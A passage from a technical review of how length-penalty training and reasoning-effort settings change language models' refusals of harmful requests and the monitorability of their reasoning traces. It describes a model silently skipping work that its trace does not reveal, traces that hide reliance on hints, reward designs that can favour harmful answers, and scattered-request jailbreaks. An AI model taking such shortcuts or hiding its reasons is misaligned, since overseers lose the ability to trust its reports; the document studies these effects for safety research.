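Zeng and colleagues started from a different model and merged it with a second one by averaging their weights. The average trace fell by five-sixths, from 1,378 tokens to 224, and the safe-response rate rose from 71.5% to 75.2%. The rise is only 1.2 standard errors, so safety probably stayed about the same. This is strong evidence that a large cut in reasoning need not make a model less safe. It is weaker evidence about L1, because the second model in a merge contributes its own safety training along with its shorter style, and that training could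 have offset a loss of safety from the shorter traces.

### A preference-trained alternative

Zeng and colleagues also trained their own shortened models to see whether the losses were avoidable. They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard training method, on two public preference datasets, keeping only pairs in which the preferred response was both shorter and better. They trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model and went through the data once.

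On Qwen3-8B this cut traces by 19.3% on reasoning benchmarks without hurting accuracy, which went from 94.5% to 94.8% on GSM8K and from 63.0% to 63.4% on MATH-500. (Both MATH-500 scores are oddly low, since Hong and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.2% before they shortened its traces. A token limit or a fault in answer matching may be responsible.) The safe-response rate fell by 3.8 points, and AgentHarm completion was almost unchanged at 55.4%. The same recipe raised the HarmBench score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B it produced the safest model in its group.

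The paper presents this "alignment-aware" training as proof that reasoning can be shortened without losing much safety. The results show that a model can use fewer tokens on mathematics and keep most of its refusals. But the 19.3% reduction doesn't carry over to harmful requests, where the efficiency scores imply that traces shrank by only about 5%, from 682 tokens to roughly 650. The model therefore had almost as much room as before to consider whether a request was harmful. It also had lighter training than a full reinforcement learning run and saw general conversation instead of mathematics alone. Any of these differences could explain why it kept more of its safety than L1 did, and its 7.0-point gap with L1-Max is only about two standard errors.

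### The missing budget

Aggarwal and Welleck's evaluation script for L1-Exact has a setting for the requested length, but Zeng and colleagues used their own testing software and don't say whether their prompts included a length budget. They do say that they matched the testing conditions of each model and its baseline. Taken literally, this means that either the prompts for L1 had no budget sentence or the prompts for Qwen3-8B had one too.

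Again estimating from the efficiency scores, L1-Exact's traces averaged about 830 tokens on multilingual exam questions and about 550 on harmful requests, while L1-Max's averaged about 770 and about 505. If L1-Exact had obeyed a single budget, it would have written about as much on both tests. The difference suggests that there was no budget or that the model followed it loosely. Loose adherence is possible because the 1.5-billion-parameter version missed its targets by a wide margin outside mathematics.

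If the prompts contained no budget, the study measured L1's default behavior after length training, not how it responds when someone asks for a short trace. L1's published training also never included prompts without a budget. If the prompts did contain a budget, L1 and its baseline may have differed in their instructions as well as their weights. The "Be concise." result suggests that a few words about length might change the safe-response rate without any training. This would be easy to fix by giving Qwen3-8B the same budget sentence and comparing the two models again, even though Qwen3-8B will probably ignore the number.

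### How an efficiency score can hide a loss

Zeng and colleagues wanted a way to compare methods that save different numbers of tokens, so they combined savings and performance into one score:

*E* = (*S* / *S*₀)² · √(*L*₀ / *L*)

*S* and *L* are the model's test score and average trace length, and *S*₀ and *L*₀ are the baseline's. An *E* above 1 counts as a net gain. For L1-Max on HarmBench, the safety term is (58.0 / 68.8)² = 0.71 and the length term is √(682 / 505) = 1.16, so *E* is 0.83 and the method counts as a net loss.

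TokenSkip gets 0.90 × 1.17 = 1.05 from the same formula. It gave fewer safe responses than Qwen3-8B but still scores above 1 because the saved tokens outweigh the lost safety. A model that halves its traces can lose 16% of its safe responses and still score 1. L1-Max lost almost exactly that share. With the same 58.0% safe-response rate, it would have scored just above 1 if its traces had been 341 tokens long instead of 505.

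The exponents have to be chosen, and Zeng and colleagues tried nine combinations. L1-Max scored below 1 on HarmBench in eight of them and 1.04 in the ninth, which gives safety the least weight and brevity the most. Averaging over different tests is riskier. L1-Max scores 1.40 on the multilingual exam, so a plain average of that and its HarmBench score would be about 1.1, which would look like an improvement even though the model answers more harmful requests. Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting a separate score for each kind of test alongside the raw changes. For safety, the raw change is more useful, since few people who deploy a model would accept more harmful answers to save money.

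### Tests the study leaves out

The HarmBench prompts here are direct requests, so the results don't establish how well the models resist jailbreaks. A length-controlled model could refuse direct requests as often as its starting model but comply with more jailbreak attempts. It could also refuse fewer direct requests without becoming more vulnerable to jailbreaks, because those already worked on the starting model.

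There is also no test of over-refusal, which matters most for the apparent improvements. If the merged model also refused more harmless requests, its 75.2% would reflect greater caution in general. If L1 on Qwen3-8B also refused fewer harmless requests, that would suggest it has become more compliant in general, while an unchanged rate would suggest it has become worse at recognizing harm or acting on it.

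The largest omission is a control model with the same further training but no length term. Zeng and colleagues didn't test Aggarwal and Welleck's 4K control model, but it probably wouldn't have told them much, since its starting model gave safe responses to barely a fifth of the prompts. A control would be most useful at 8 billion parameters, but the laboratory's Hugging Face page lists none at that size, so someone would have to train one from Qwen3-8B. If that model also fell to about 59% on HarmBench, the mathematics training would be the likely cause. If it stayed near 69%, the length training would be the more likely cause, but the result wouldn't show whether the harm came from the shorter traces or from something else the model learned while trying to hit its targets.

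## Refusals when one model is asked for different lengths

Training a control model from Qwen3-8B would take a full reinforcement learning run. Comparing short and long traces from one budget-trained model takes less compute. A researcher can send L1 a harmful request that ends with "Think for 512 tokens.", send it again with 3,600 in place of 512, and compare the two responses. Both responses come from the same weights, so any changes made by the mathematics training are present in both.

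Comparing one model's responses at different budgets can't reveal a change that length training caused equally at every budget, though a comparison with a control model could. For example, if length training lowered the safe-response rate from 70% to 60% at every budget, a chart of the rate against the budget would be flat at 60% and wouldn't show the drop. If the rate rose with the budget, the requested length would matter in this model, but longer reasoning might not be the cause. If training rewarded refusals more at some budgets than at others, the model could have learned to refuse more at those budgets regardless of how much it reasoned.

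### Safety training with a length budget

Balaji and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory made this comparison in September 2025. L1 did poorly on jailbreak queries, so they first trained the 1.5- and 8-billion-parameter L1 models for another 300 iterations on prompts from SafeChain, a safety dataset for reasoning models. Each prompt ended with an instruction to think for a specific number of tokens, drawn at random up to 4,000. The reward combined a safety verdict from Llama Guard 3 with a length penalty. They call the resulting models SL1.

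The researchers describe the 8-billion-parameter L1 as a fine-tuned version of DeepScaleR, which can't be right, since DeepScaleR has only 1.5 billion parameters. This error would undermine a comparison between L1 and its starting model, but it doesn't affect the comparisons between budgets, because each one uses the same weights throughout.

They then gave the SL1 models the 60 StrongREJECT queries with requests for 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. The safe-response rate rose with the requested length. Most of the scores appear only on a chart, but the text gives a rate of 40% at 512 tokens, without specifying the model size. At that rate, the model gave unsafe responses to 36 of the 60 queries even after safety training.

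The study also covers quantization, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. Reducing the weights to 4 bits lowered the 40% figure to 10%, while 8-bit versions lost 3 to 7%.

### How far to trust the trend

With 60 queries, the 40% score at 512 tokens has a standard error of about 6 points. The precision of the comparison between budgets depends on how the response to each query changed. For example, if the number of safe responses rose from 24 at 512 tokens to 33 at 3,600, the gain would be 15 points. If the two sets of responses were independent, that gain would have a standard error of 9.0 points and could easily be due to chance. But if 12 queries switched from unsafe to safe and 3 switched the other way, the standard error would be 6.2 points, and the gain would be hard to dismiss as chance. The paper reports only overall rates, so readers can't tell which case is closer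 to the truth.

The direction of the trend is better evidence than any single gap between scores. If length made no difference, the chance of four scores appearing in rising order would be 1 in 24, ignoring ties. A similar rise at both model sizes would be even less likely to happen by chance.

One published comparison doesn't fit the test as described. Balaji and colleagues write that the 8-bit version of the smaller model, when asked for 2,048 tokens, scored 1.4% below the full-precision version when asked for 1,024. With one response to each of 60 queries, unequal scores must differ by at least one query, or 1.7 points. Their AIME scores have the same problem, since no number of correct answers to 30 problems gives 12.66%. Perhaps they averaged several runs or read values off a chart. Averaging would make the rates somewhat steadier, but 60 queries would still be a small sample of possible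 jailbreaks.

A larger concern is that Llama Guard 3 supplied both the training reward and the test score. In the audit by Zeng and colleagues, it passed about one unsafe response in ten. Reinforcement learning makes any response that passes the judge more likely, including responses that pass by mistake, so the miss rate on SL1 could well be higher. This mostly casts doubt on the claim that SL1 is safer than L1. It affects the trend with length less, because the same judge scored every budget. But if Llama Guard passes unsafe responses more often when they are long and vague than when they are short, measured safety could rise with the budget even if the model became no safer. Balaji and colleagues mention three other evaluators, including HarmBench's classifier. Scoring the same responses with one of those would be an easy check.

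The paper also doesn't report how many tokens the models wrote on the harmful queries. It gives reasoning times, but these appear to be calculated from the requested lengths. The 8-bit model generated 107.33 tokens per second, and 2,048 divided by 107.33 is 19.08, exactly the time in seconds that the paper reports. The original L1 missed its targets by a wide margin outside mathematics, especially at large budgets, so a request for 3,600 tokens may have produced far fewer. The trend therefore relates safety to the length requested in the prompt.

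A model with the same SafeChain training but no length term would show whether the length term changed how safe the model could become. It would also help to see how the safety scores of the 1.5-billion-parameter L1 varied with requested length before any safety training. No safety reward had shaped that model's response to the requested length, so a rise in its scores would be easier to attribute to reasoning. Balaji and colleagues tested it at increasing lengths, but they comment only on how low its scores were.

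### What the reward pays for a short refusal

SL1's length penalty could have affected refusals directly, but Balaji and colleagues don't state its size. They started from L1-Exact and used its wording, so a reasonable guess is that they kept its reward and replaced correctness with safety. A safe response would then earn 1 and an unsafe one 0, minus *α* for each token over or under the requested length. The figures below also assume that they kept Aggarwal and Welleck's *α* of 0.0003.

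If the prompt asks for 3,600 tokens and the model outputs only a 50-token refusal, it misses the target by 3,550 tokens, for a penalty of 3,550 × 0.0003 = 1.065. The reward for being safe is 1, so the total reward is −0.065. This is lower than the reward of 0 for an unsafe answer of exactly 3,600 tokens.

| Requested length | Safe, 50 tokens in all | Safe, 700 tokens in all | Unsafe, requested length |
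|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2,048 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 3,600 | −0.065 | 0.13 | 0 |

A 50-token output is an extreme case for a reasoning model. The 700-token column is closer to what Qwen3-8B wrote on HarmBench without a budget, and in that column the safe response keeps a small advantage even at a requested length of 3,600 tokens. The 50-token refusal loses its advantage when the requested length exceeds about 3,380 tokens. If the requested lengths in training were spread evenly up to 4,000 tokens, about 15% of them were above that point.

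GRPO scores outputs relative to one another, which magnifies a deficit as small as 0.065. If four outputs for a 3,600-token request consist of three 50-token refusals and one full-length unsafe answer, the unsafe answer scores about 1.7 and each refusal about −0.6, so the training step makes the harmful answer more likely. If one of those refusals instead came after 3,550 tokens of reasoning, it would get the full reward of 1 and score about 1.7, while the unsafe answer would drop to about −0.5.

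So much depends on whether the model ever writes long refusals during training. L1-Exact probably does, because its earlier training taught it to fill the requested length. But the reward is the same whether those 3,550 tokens contain careful reasoning about the request or one repeated sentence. If SL1 learned to pad its refusals, a high safe-response rate at 3,600 tokens could reflect very little extra reasoning about the request.

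The penalty on short refusals is largest at long budgets, so by itself it should have made SL1 less safe at 3,600 tokens than at 512. Balaji and colleagues found that SL1 was safer at 3,600. If *α* was near 0.0003, this trend appeared despite the penalty, which modestly supports the view that more room to reason improves safety. The support would be stronger if the paper reported *α* and the actual lengths.

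The L1-Max reward would avoid the problem, because a 50-token refusal to a request for at most 3,600 tokens would earn the full 1 and an unsafe answer would earn 0. But it would not reward the model for reasoning at length about a harmful request. Budgets of 512 and 3,600 tokens might then produce traces of nearly the same length, and the experiment could not measure the effect of length on safety.

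### Effort levels in gpt-oss

Effort levels allow the same comparison in larger models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models accept low, medium and high effort. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) used these settings to test whether the models refuse when a text implies a harmful aim but doesn't state it in any one place.

They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, another standard test set, and scattered pieces of each through a text that ended with a neutral question. The model had to put the pieces together before there was anything to refuse. In some tests the prompt held only the pieces and the question, and in others the pieces were spread through as many as 64,000 tokens of unrelated material. A second language model scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only a 5 as unsafe. Their "safety ratio"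 can therefore overstate safety, because a response with prohibited content that falls short of what the user wanted can score 4 and count as safe.

The results for gpt-oss-120b, averaged over three ways of dividing up the requests, were:

| Surrounding text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

Without surrounding text, moving from low to medium effort cut unsafe responses by about two-thirds, and moving from medium to high made no detectable difference. With long surrounding text, each increase in effort raised the share of safe responses by more than 20 percentage points, but more than a third of responses were still unsafe at high effort.

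Fu and colleagues also give figures of 27.0%, 64.6% and 80.4% across context lengths. The low-effort figure, 27.0%, can't be a plain average of the three lengths they tested (no added text, 16,000 tokens and 64,000 tokens). The results at the other two lengths were 72% and 12%, so the average would be at least 28% even if every response at 16,000 tokens had been unsafe. The separate figures for each length are therefore safer to use.

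Reasoning effort probably matters less when the harm is obvious. When the prompt contained the harmful request word for word, gpt-oss-120b scored between 98% and 100% at its default setting, so more reasoning could improve its score very little. The low scores on scattered requests don't come from a failure to put the pieces together, because a model that failed at that would have no harmful answer to give and would look safe.

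For the smaller gpt-oss-20b, the researchers measured how much the model wrote at each setting, using texts of 16,000 tokens:

| Effort | Average trace, in characters | Safe | Unsafe, harm not recognized | Unsafe, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

These traces run from about 80 tokens to just under 1,000, at roughly four characters per token. Most of the improvement came from cases where the model, at low effort, pieced together the request in its trace without identifying it as harmful. Cases where the model gave a warning and then complied also became rarer, but by much less.

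One of the paper's examples, about an attack on a software flaw, shows how this can happen. At low effort, the model's reasoning went straight to planning the answer. At medium effort, the model considered the usage policy, concluded that a description was allowed, and gave a response that the judge scored 4. At high effort, it also began by planning an answer, but it returned to the policy several times and then refused. A length limit that cut off the high-effort trace halfway could have changed the outcome. However, Fu and colleagues chose this example as an illustration, and in another example the model refused at medium effort.

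The model weights were fixed in all of this evidence, so the effort setting did change the results, but it may not have done so through trace length alone. OpenAI trained the models to respond to the setting, and that training may have linked other behaviors to it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that effort could affect the style of the response or how readily the model applies its safety policy. Refusing may also partly cause the longer traces, because once the model identifies a request as harmful, it has a policy to discuss.

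The benefit doesn't extend to every kind of attack. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Strong but Brittle* that higher effort gave gpt-oss no added protection against the attacks they tested.

### Commercial models

Developers of commercial models could easily publish refusal rates at each effort level, since they already run the tests and control the setting. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the models, OpenAI explains that it shows performance as a curve across effort levels instead of a single score. It also credits reasoning with helping its models resist attempts to get around their safety rules. But the card's main table on disallowed content gives one figure per model in each category, with no effort level. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, avoided unsafe output on 93.4% of difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing, and the table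 doesn't show whether that figure would be lower at low effort.

*RT-Safe* (2026) compares effort levels for AI agents that act in a real-time environment, but it counts collisions instead of refusals. The collision count for a model listed as Sol fell from 36.8 at low effort to 28.2 at medium, then rose to 31.5 at the higher setting, so whether more reasoning appears to make the agent safer depends on which levels are compared. Each figure is based on 36 episodes, so the rise after medium may be noise.

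Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* compares Claude Opus 4.1 in standard mode and with extended thinking, in which the model writes a long trace. The model gave harmless responses to 98.45% of requests that violated the company's rules in standard mode and to 99.06% with extended thinking. Harmful responses would therefore fall by about two-fifths, from 1.55% to 0.94%. But the published margins of error are 0.46 and 0.36 points, which combine to about 0.58 if the errors are independent, so the 0.61-point difference is barely larger than its margin of error.

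Jailbreaks can give a different result from those ordinary requests. When OpenAI tested Claude models on several jailbreak scenarios, the models did better on one of them with reasoning disabled. A longer trace gives a model more chance to notice a deception, but it may also let the model develop the jailbreak's false premise further.

More reasoning can also increase over-refusal. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on a later Anthropic system card, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and that extended thinking raised the rate. The increase matters little at such low levels, but it could matter much more in the gpt-oss results, for which Fu and colleagues give no over-refusal rates by effort level. They did measure over-refusal in two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. The safer version raised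 the safety ratio on scattered requests from 34% to 82%, but it refused 41% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for the original model.

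## Length penalties compared with the same training without the penalty

Showing how a length penalty changed a model's weights requires a control model trained without the penalty, because comparing one model at several budgets can't isolate that effect. The control is easy to produce with the same code and data by setting the penalty's coefficient in the reward to zero.

In a two-week experiment in early 2026, two researchers trained models with and without a length penalty and gave them 2,500 tasks involving fraud and deception. The penalty made refusals blunter but barely changed how often the models refused.

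### A reward for short correct answers

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, introduced the reward that this experiment used:

*R* = accuracy × (1 − *α* · sigmoid(*z*))

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program calculates *z* by subtracting the average length of all correct answers to the same problem from the length of a correct answer, then dividing by the standard deviation of those answers' lengths. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), turns *z* into a number between 0 and 1. The result is 0.5 for an answer of average length, lower for shorter answers and higher for longer ones. The developer sets *α* to at least 0 and less than 1 before training starts. The prompt doesn't mention length, so users can't adjust the length afterwards as they could with L1.

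Suppose a model writes four answers to one problem, three of them correct, and *α* is 0.4. The correct answers average 2,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 816. The score in the table is each answer's reward minus the average reward of the other three, which is how Arora and Zanette compared answers within a group.

| Answer | *z* | Reward, *α* = 0.4 | Score, *α* = 0.4 | Score, *α* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
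| Correct, 1,000 tokens | −1.22 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 1.22 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | | 0 | −0.80 | −1.00 |

Training makes all three correct answers more likely, but it reinforces the shortest more than three times as strongly as the longest. The wrong answer gains nothing from being short. Because *α* is below 1, even a very long correct answer earns a higher reward than any wrong one.

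"Short" here is relative to the problem. If the correct answers to a hard problem average 10,000 tokens, one of 9,000 counts as short, so the model isn't penalized for giving longer answers to hard problems than to easy ones.

Arora and Zanette left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a small *α* gives a weak penalty. With the division, the size of *α* doesn't matter when every answer in a group is correct, for the same reason as in L1's all-correct groups. They calculated that if the rewards in such a group are spread evenly, the shortest answer scores √3, or about 1.7, for any *α* above zero. When they tried training with the division, answers shortened very quickly and accuracy dropped sharply.

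### How much a control can change the picture

Arora and Zanette trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distilled models for 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems, at several values of *α*. The run with *α* = 0 is the control. These are their results on MATH-500:

| Version | 1.5B, tokens | 1.5B, accuracy | 7B, tokens | 7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,310 | 84.7% | 4,044 | 93.3% |
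| *α* = 0 | 3,469 | 85.3% | 3,340 | 92.7% |
| *α* = 0.1 | 2,692 | 81.9% | 2,824 | 92.1% |
| *α* = 0.2 | 2,350 | 82.9% | 1,978 | 88.3% |
| *α* = 0.4 | 1,716 | 73.0% | 1,719 | 83.3% |

The smaller model's answers shrank by 35% in the control run, which used the same training without the length penalty. With the penalty at *α* = 0.2, they were 2,960 tokens shorter than the original model's, compared with 1,841 tokens shorter in the control run. For the larger model, the control accounts for about a third of the reduction. Arora and Zanette later traced the shortening in the control runs to their training software, which divided each answer's contribution by its length. With that division removed, training without a penalty left the length unchanged.

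On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, the control run without a penalty instead lengthened the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers from 676 to 1,283 tokens, and accuracy rose from 76.3% to 85.8%. With the penalty at *α* = 0.1, answers averaged 688 tokens. The penalty therefore cut length by almost half relative to the control, even though the answers were about as long as the original model's.

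So ordinary mathematics training can shorten or lengthen reasoning by a large amount, depending on the test and on details of the software.

The penalty also shortened responses to easy problems much more than responses to hard ones. For the 7-billion-parameter model, *α* = 0.2 reduced length by 21% relative to the control on AIME 2024, and by 82% on GSM8K. When asked for 1 + 1, the original model discussed binary numbers, set theory, Roman numerals and the axioms of arithmetic before answering 2, while the version trained with *α* = 0.4 used three sentences. It's an open question whether a model treats an obviously harmful request like an easy problem, where most of the reasoning is unnecessary.

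### Why wrong answers usually escape the penalty

A length penalty on wrong answers would give the model an incentive to fail in fewer tokens on problems it can't solve. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much damage this does. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 steps, keeping the bonus for short correct answers fixed and varying the weight of a length term on wrong answers. Before this training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500 with 5,553 tokens per answer.

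| Weight of the length term on wrong answers | Accuracy after training | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Training with a length penalty ended in collapse even when the penalty's weight was only 0.01, one-thirtieth of the bonus for correct answers. Lee and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which gives even a tiny length term its full effect when every answer in a group is wrong, as it did in L1's training.

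The table is weaker evidence than it looks. Only one of the five runs survived, and even if the weight had no effect, there was a 40% chance that the survivor would be one of the two runs with a weight of zero. The wider comparison of 11 reward designs gives more support, because designs with a continuous penalty on wrong answers collapsed consistently and the others were mostly stable. As printed, the formula for the runs with nonzero weights deducts most from short wrong answers, but the explanation depends on the deduction growing with length. Either the formula has a sign error or the explanation doesn't cover these runs.

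The second run without any term on wrong answers shows that exempting them from the length penalty isn't enough to prevent collapse. Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, restricted the penalty even further, to problems that the model got right in all eight attempts, and only to answers longer than the median correct one. Their models also collapsed if training went on too long. A collapsed model gave a wrong answer immediately, with no reasoning.

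L1-Exact's reward applies its length term to wrong answers, but the length targets are random and can require longer or shorter output, so the term does not steadily push output length toward zero.

If training with a length penalty makes a model collapse, its useless answers to harmful requests could be counted as safe. Researchers should therefore confirm that the penalized model can still solve problems before interpreting its refusals. In the two-week experiment, the model maintained its accuracy on AIME 2025 during training.

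### From mathematics to everything else

None of this training involves harmful requests, so it could affect responses to them only if the shortening carries over to other kinds of prompts, which it seems to do. Li and colleagues used only mathematics problems to train MiMo-7B-RL, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, to give shorter answers. Its answers also became 35% shorter on GPQA, 33% on general knowledge questions, 32% on programming tasks, 23% on a test of following instructions and 22% on logic puzzles. Scores changed little, except for a 3.7-point gain in programming, where many of the original answers had hit the token limit.

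The same thing happened in a much larger model with 309 billion parameters. Training it to shorten its answers to mathematics, programming and logic problems cut the number of rounds it took as a software agent from 110 to 96, though the training included no agent tasks. In a separate run, compression training on agent tasks alone shortened its GPQA answers by 44%.

These comparisons use the model before compression as the baseline, which is the weakness that Arora and Zanette's control exposed. But when Li and colleagues resumed ordinary training after the compression stage, answers grew longer again. In one case a 21% reduction shrank to 10%. Ordinary training evidently made these models' answers longer, so the penalty probably caused the shortening.

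During compression, the model also wrote its traces in fragments such as "cosine even, sine odd" instead of full sentences, and it used "but" and "however" less often. Most of these changes reversed when ordinary training resumed.

### Refusals with and without the penalty

The two-week experiment comes closest to providing the missing control for refusals. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on about 2,400 of the mathematics problems that Arora and Zanette collected. They used Arora and Zanette's reward, again without dividing by the standard deviation. The runs with *α* = 0 and *α* = 0.4 used the same problems and the same 100 steps. The researchers also tested the 7-billion-parameter models that Arora and Zanette had trained.

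The 2,500 fraud and deception tasks came from SALAD-Bench, a large collection of harmful requests. A language model sorted the responses into full compliance, compliance with caveats, soft refusal (with an explanation) and hard refusal (terse). The researchers expected the penalty to favor the two shortest kinds of response, hard refusal and full compliance.

They were half right. Hard refusals rose in all three models and soft refusals fell. Compliance shifted only slightly, and not in the same direction in every model. The researchers expressed the rise in hard refusals in standard errors, which work out to gaps of roughly these sizes:

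| Model | Rise in hard refusals, *α* = 0.4 against *α* = 0 | In standard errors of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | about 5 points | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | about 8 points | 7.1 |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | about 3 points | 2.4 |

These standard errors account for variation from the choice of test prompts but not for differences between training runs, which can be large, as they were between the two runs without a term on wrong answers in Lee and colleagues' study.

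The rise in hard refusals is probably weak evidence of any change in how the models recognize harm. The penalty counted the tokens of the final answer as well as the trace, so the models had a direct incentive to write shorter answers. Leaving the explanation out of a refusal makes it a hard refusal, even if the reasoning that led to it was as careful as before.

The overall refusal rate is more informative. With 2,500 tasks, the difference between two rates has a standard error of at most 1.4 points, so a drop as large as the 10 points seen with L1 on Qwen3-8B would have been easy to detect. The length penalty therefore did not make refusals much rarer for these models and tasks.

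This comparison doesn't show that L1's training was harmless, because it used a different reward and shorter training, and it tested only one kind of harm, fraud. It also can't detect damage from the mathematics training itself, since both models in each pair had that training. Detecting that would require comparing the *α* = 0 models with the originals.

The researchers don't report results for jailbreaks or over-refusal. They tested Qwen3-4B on 100 real conversations from a general chat benchmark, and a judge found no clear difference between the versions trained with and without the penalty in confident errors, confusion, hostility or the amount of information. This result makes a broad change in character unlikely, but the sample was small and consisted mostly of ordinary requests.

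### Shortcuts

The penalty did change how the models approached some tasks. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelled word, "independant", and asked it to count the spelling errors. The original model checked the text word by word and was right in 94 of 100 attempts. The penalized model was right in 84, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at a time and reported no errors. The gap is 2.3 standard errors, and the comparison is with the original model rather than the control, so the penalty may not account for all of it. When the prompt asked for step-by-step work, the penalized model went back to checking word by word.

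The model trained with the length penalty chose the paragraph method at the very start of its trace. A length penalty can therefore change a model's plan as well as shorten its wording, and a model might similarly decide at the start not to look closely at a request. Fraud tasks might not reveal this, because many are obviously harmful. The scattered requests that Fu and colleagues gave to gpt-oss would be a better test.

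In a second task, the models had to move one function out of a block of code and return the whole block. The most heavily compressed version of Qwen3-4B often stopped before it had copied out the remaining functions. On two tasks where its success rate had dropped, none of the omitted functions needed any change. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later function did need changing, performance recovered fully. They describe this as a nuanced form of laziness, since the model still did the part that took thought. (This version had 60 more training steps than its control, all with a stronger penalty, so the two aren't perfectly matched.)

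A judge that read the traces found no sign of the decision to leave code out, so anyone relying on the traces would have missed this kind of shortcut.

### Whether the trace reveals a hint

That problem concerns monitorability, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines as the ability of a monitor to predict properties of interest about a model's behavior. Monitorability is different from refusal. A model could explain in its trace how it will help with a fraud and then help, or it could refuse every harmful request and give no reason. Good monitorability would let developers catch more harmful answers after the fact, but it does not indicate how many the model gives.

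The usual test gives a model a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and a monitor can check whether the trace mentions that influence. The two-week experiment ran 5,000 MMLU questions with several kinds of hint. It measured how many of the traces for switched answers used the hint as a reason for the choice.

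In both models that the researchers had trained themselves, this disclosure rate rose with the value of *α* and with the number of training steps. It rose roughly linearly with how much the penalty had shortened the models' mathematics answers.

The researchers also asked the models afterwards whether the hint had been a significant input. They asked in two forms, with yes the honest answer to one and no the honest answer to the other, so that a model couldn't score well by agreeing with every question. When the trace had mentioned the hint, the penalized model was more likely to admit using it. This was also true when it read a trace written by the original model, so the difference didn't come only from the traces it had written itself.

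### Separating length from the rest by reweighting

The original model's shorter traces may already have disclosed the hint more often, and the penalty may only have made the model write more of them. The researchers tested this without further training. They took the original model's disclosure rate at each trace length and calculated what its overall rate would be if its traces had the same distribution of lengths as the penalized model's.

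Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Trace length | Original model's disclosure rate | Share of original model's traces | Share of penalized model's traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Medium | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Long | 20% | 60% | 10% |

The original model's overall disclosure rate is 0.10 × 40 + 0.30 × 50 + 0.60 × 20 = 31%. With the penalized model's lengths, the same rates give 0.40 × 40 + 0.50 × 50 + 0.10 × 20 = 43%, so the change in lengths alone would raise disclosure by 12 points. If the penalized model discloses the hint 60% of the time, the total rise is 29 points, and the remaining 17 points (59% of the rise) must have another cause.

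The researchers' actual figure for Qwen3-4B with the strongest penalty was also about 59%. Traces of the same length had become more open about the hint, so the penalty did more than make the model produce its shorter traces more often. The researchers could not explain the rest of the effect. They looked for an internal direction in the model corresponding to openness, but they didn't trust the one they built because it steered the model toward disclosure and not away from it.

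The other 41% may not be an effect of length. The questions that produce short traces may also be the ones where the model has most reason to mention the hint, in which case length only reflects the kind of question. The two models also switch to the hint on different questions, which changes the sample. Because the calculation starts from the original model instead of the control, the unexplained part includes any effect of the mathematics training itself.

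The same arithmetic would work for refusals if someone had the trace length and label for every prompt.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

An earlier test of Arora and Zanette's models had found the opposite, that disclosure fell as the penalty grew. That test searched the traces for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". The two-week experiment used a language model as the judge and counted a trace only if the model wrote that its answer depended on the hint. If a model writes that the professor favors C but that it should think independently, its trace counts as disclosure under the keyword rule but not under the judge's rule, because the model then claims to have reached C by itself.

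The two rules gave conflicting results on the same models. When the researchers counted mentions again, they reproduced the earlier figures within the margin of error for all but one version. A plausible reason for the conflict is that a length penalty removes passing remarks first. If the model notes the professor's opinion and then sets it aside, the remark uses tokens without leading to the answer, but a model that relies on the hint needs to state it. Mentions would then fall while the share of traces that state reliance on the hint rises.

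I̶t̶ is hard to call either rule the correct one.

 

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also favors a judge over a keyword search, because a trace can repeat the words of a hint that had no influence on the reasoning. It further argues that a trace can be faithful without stating the hint at all. In the two-week experiment, even moving the hint from the start of the prompt to the middle or the end changed the disclosure rate considerably.

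### Other evidence on monitorability

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three kinds of length training on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. One was L1's reward for hitting a requested length. Another simply cut off every answer at a fixed limit during training. The last was a penalty from the developers of the Kimi models, which ranks answers by length within their group:

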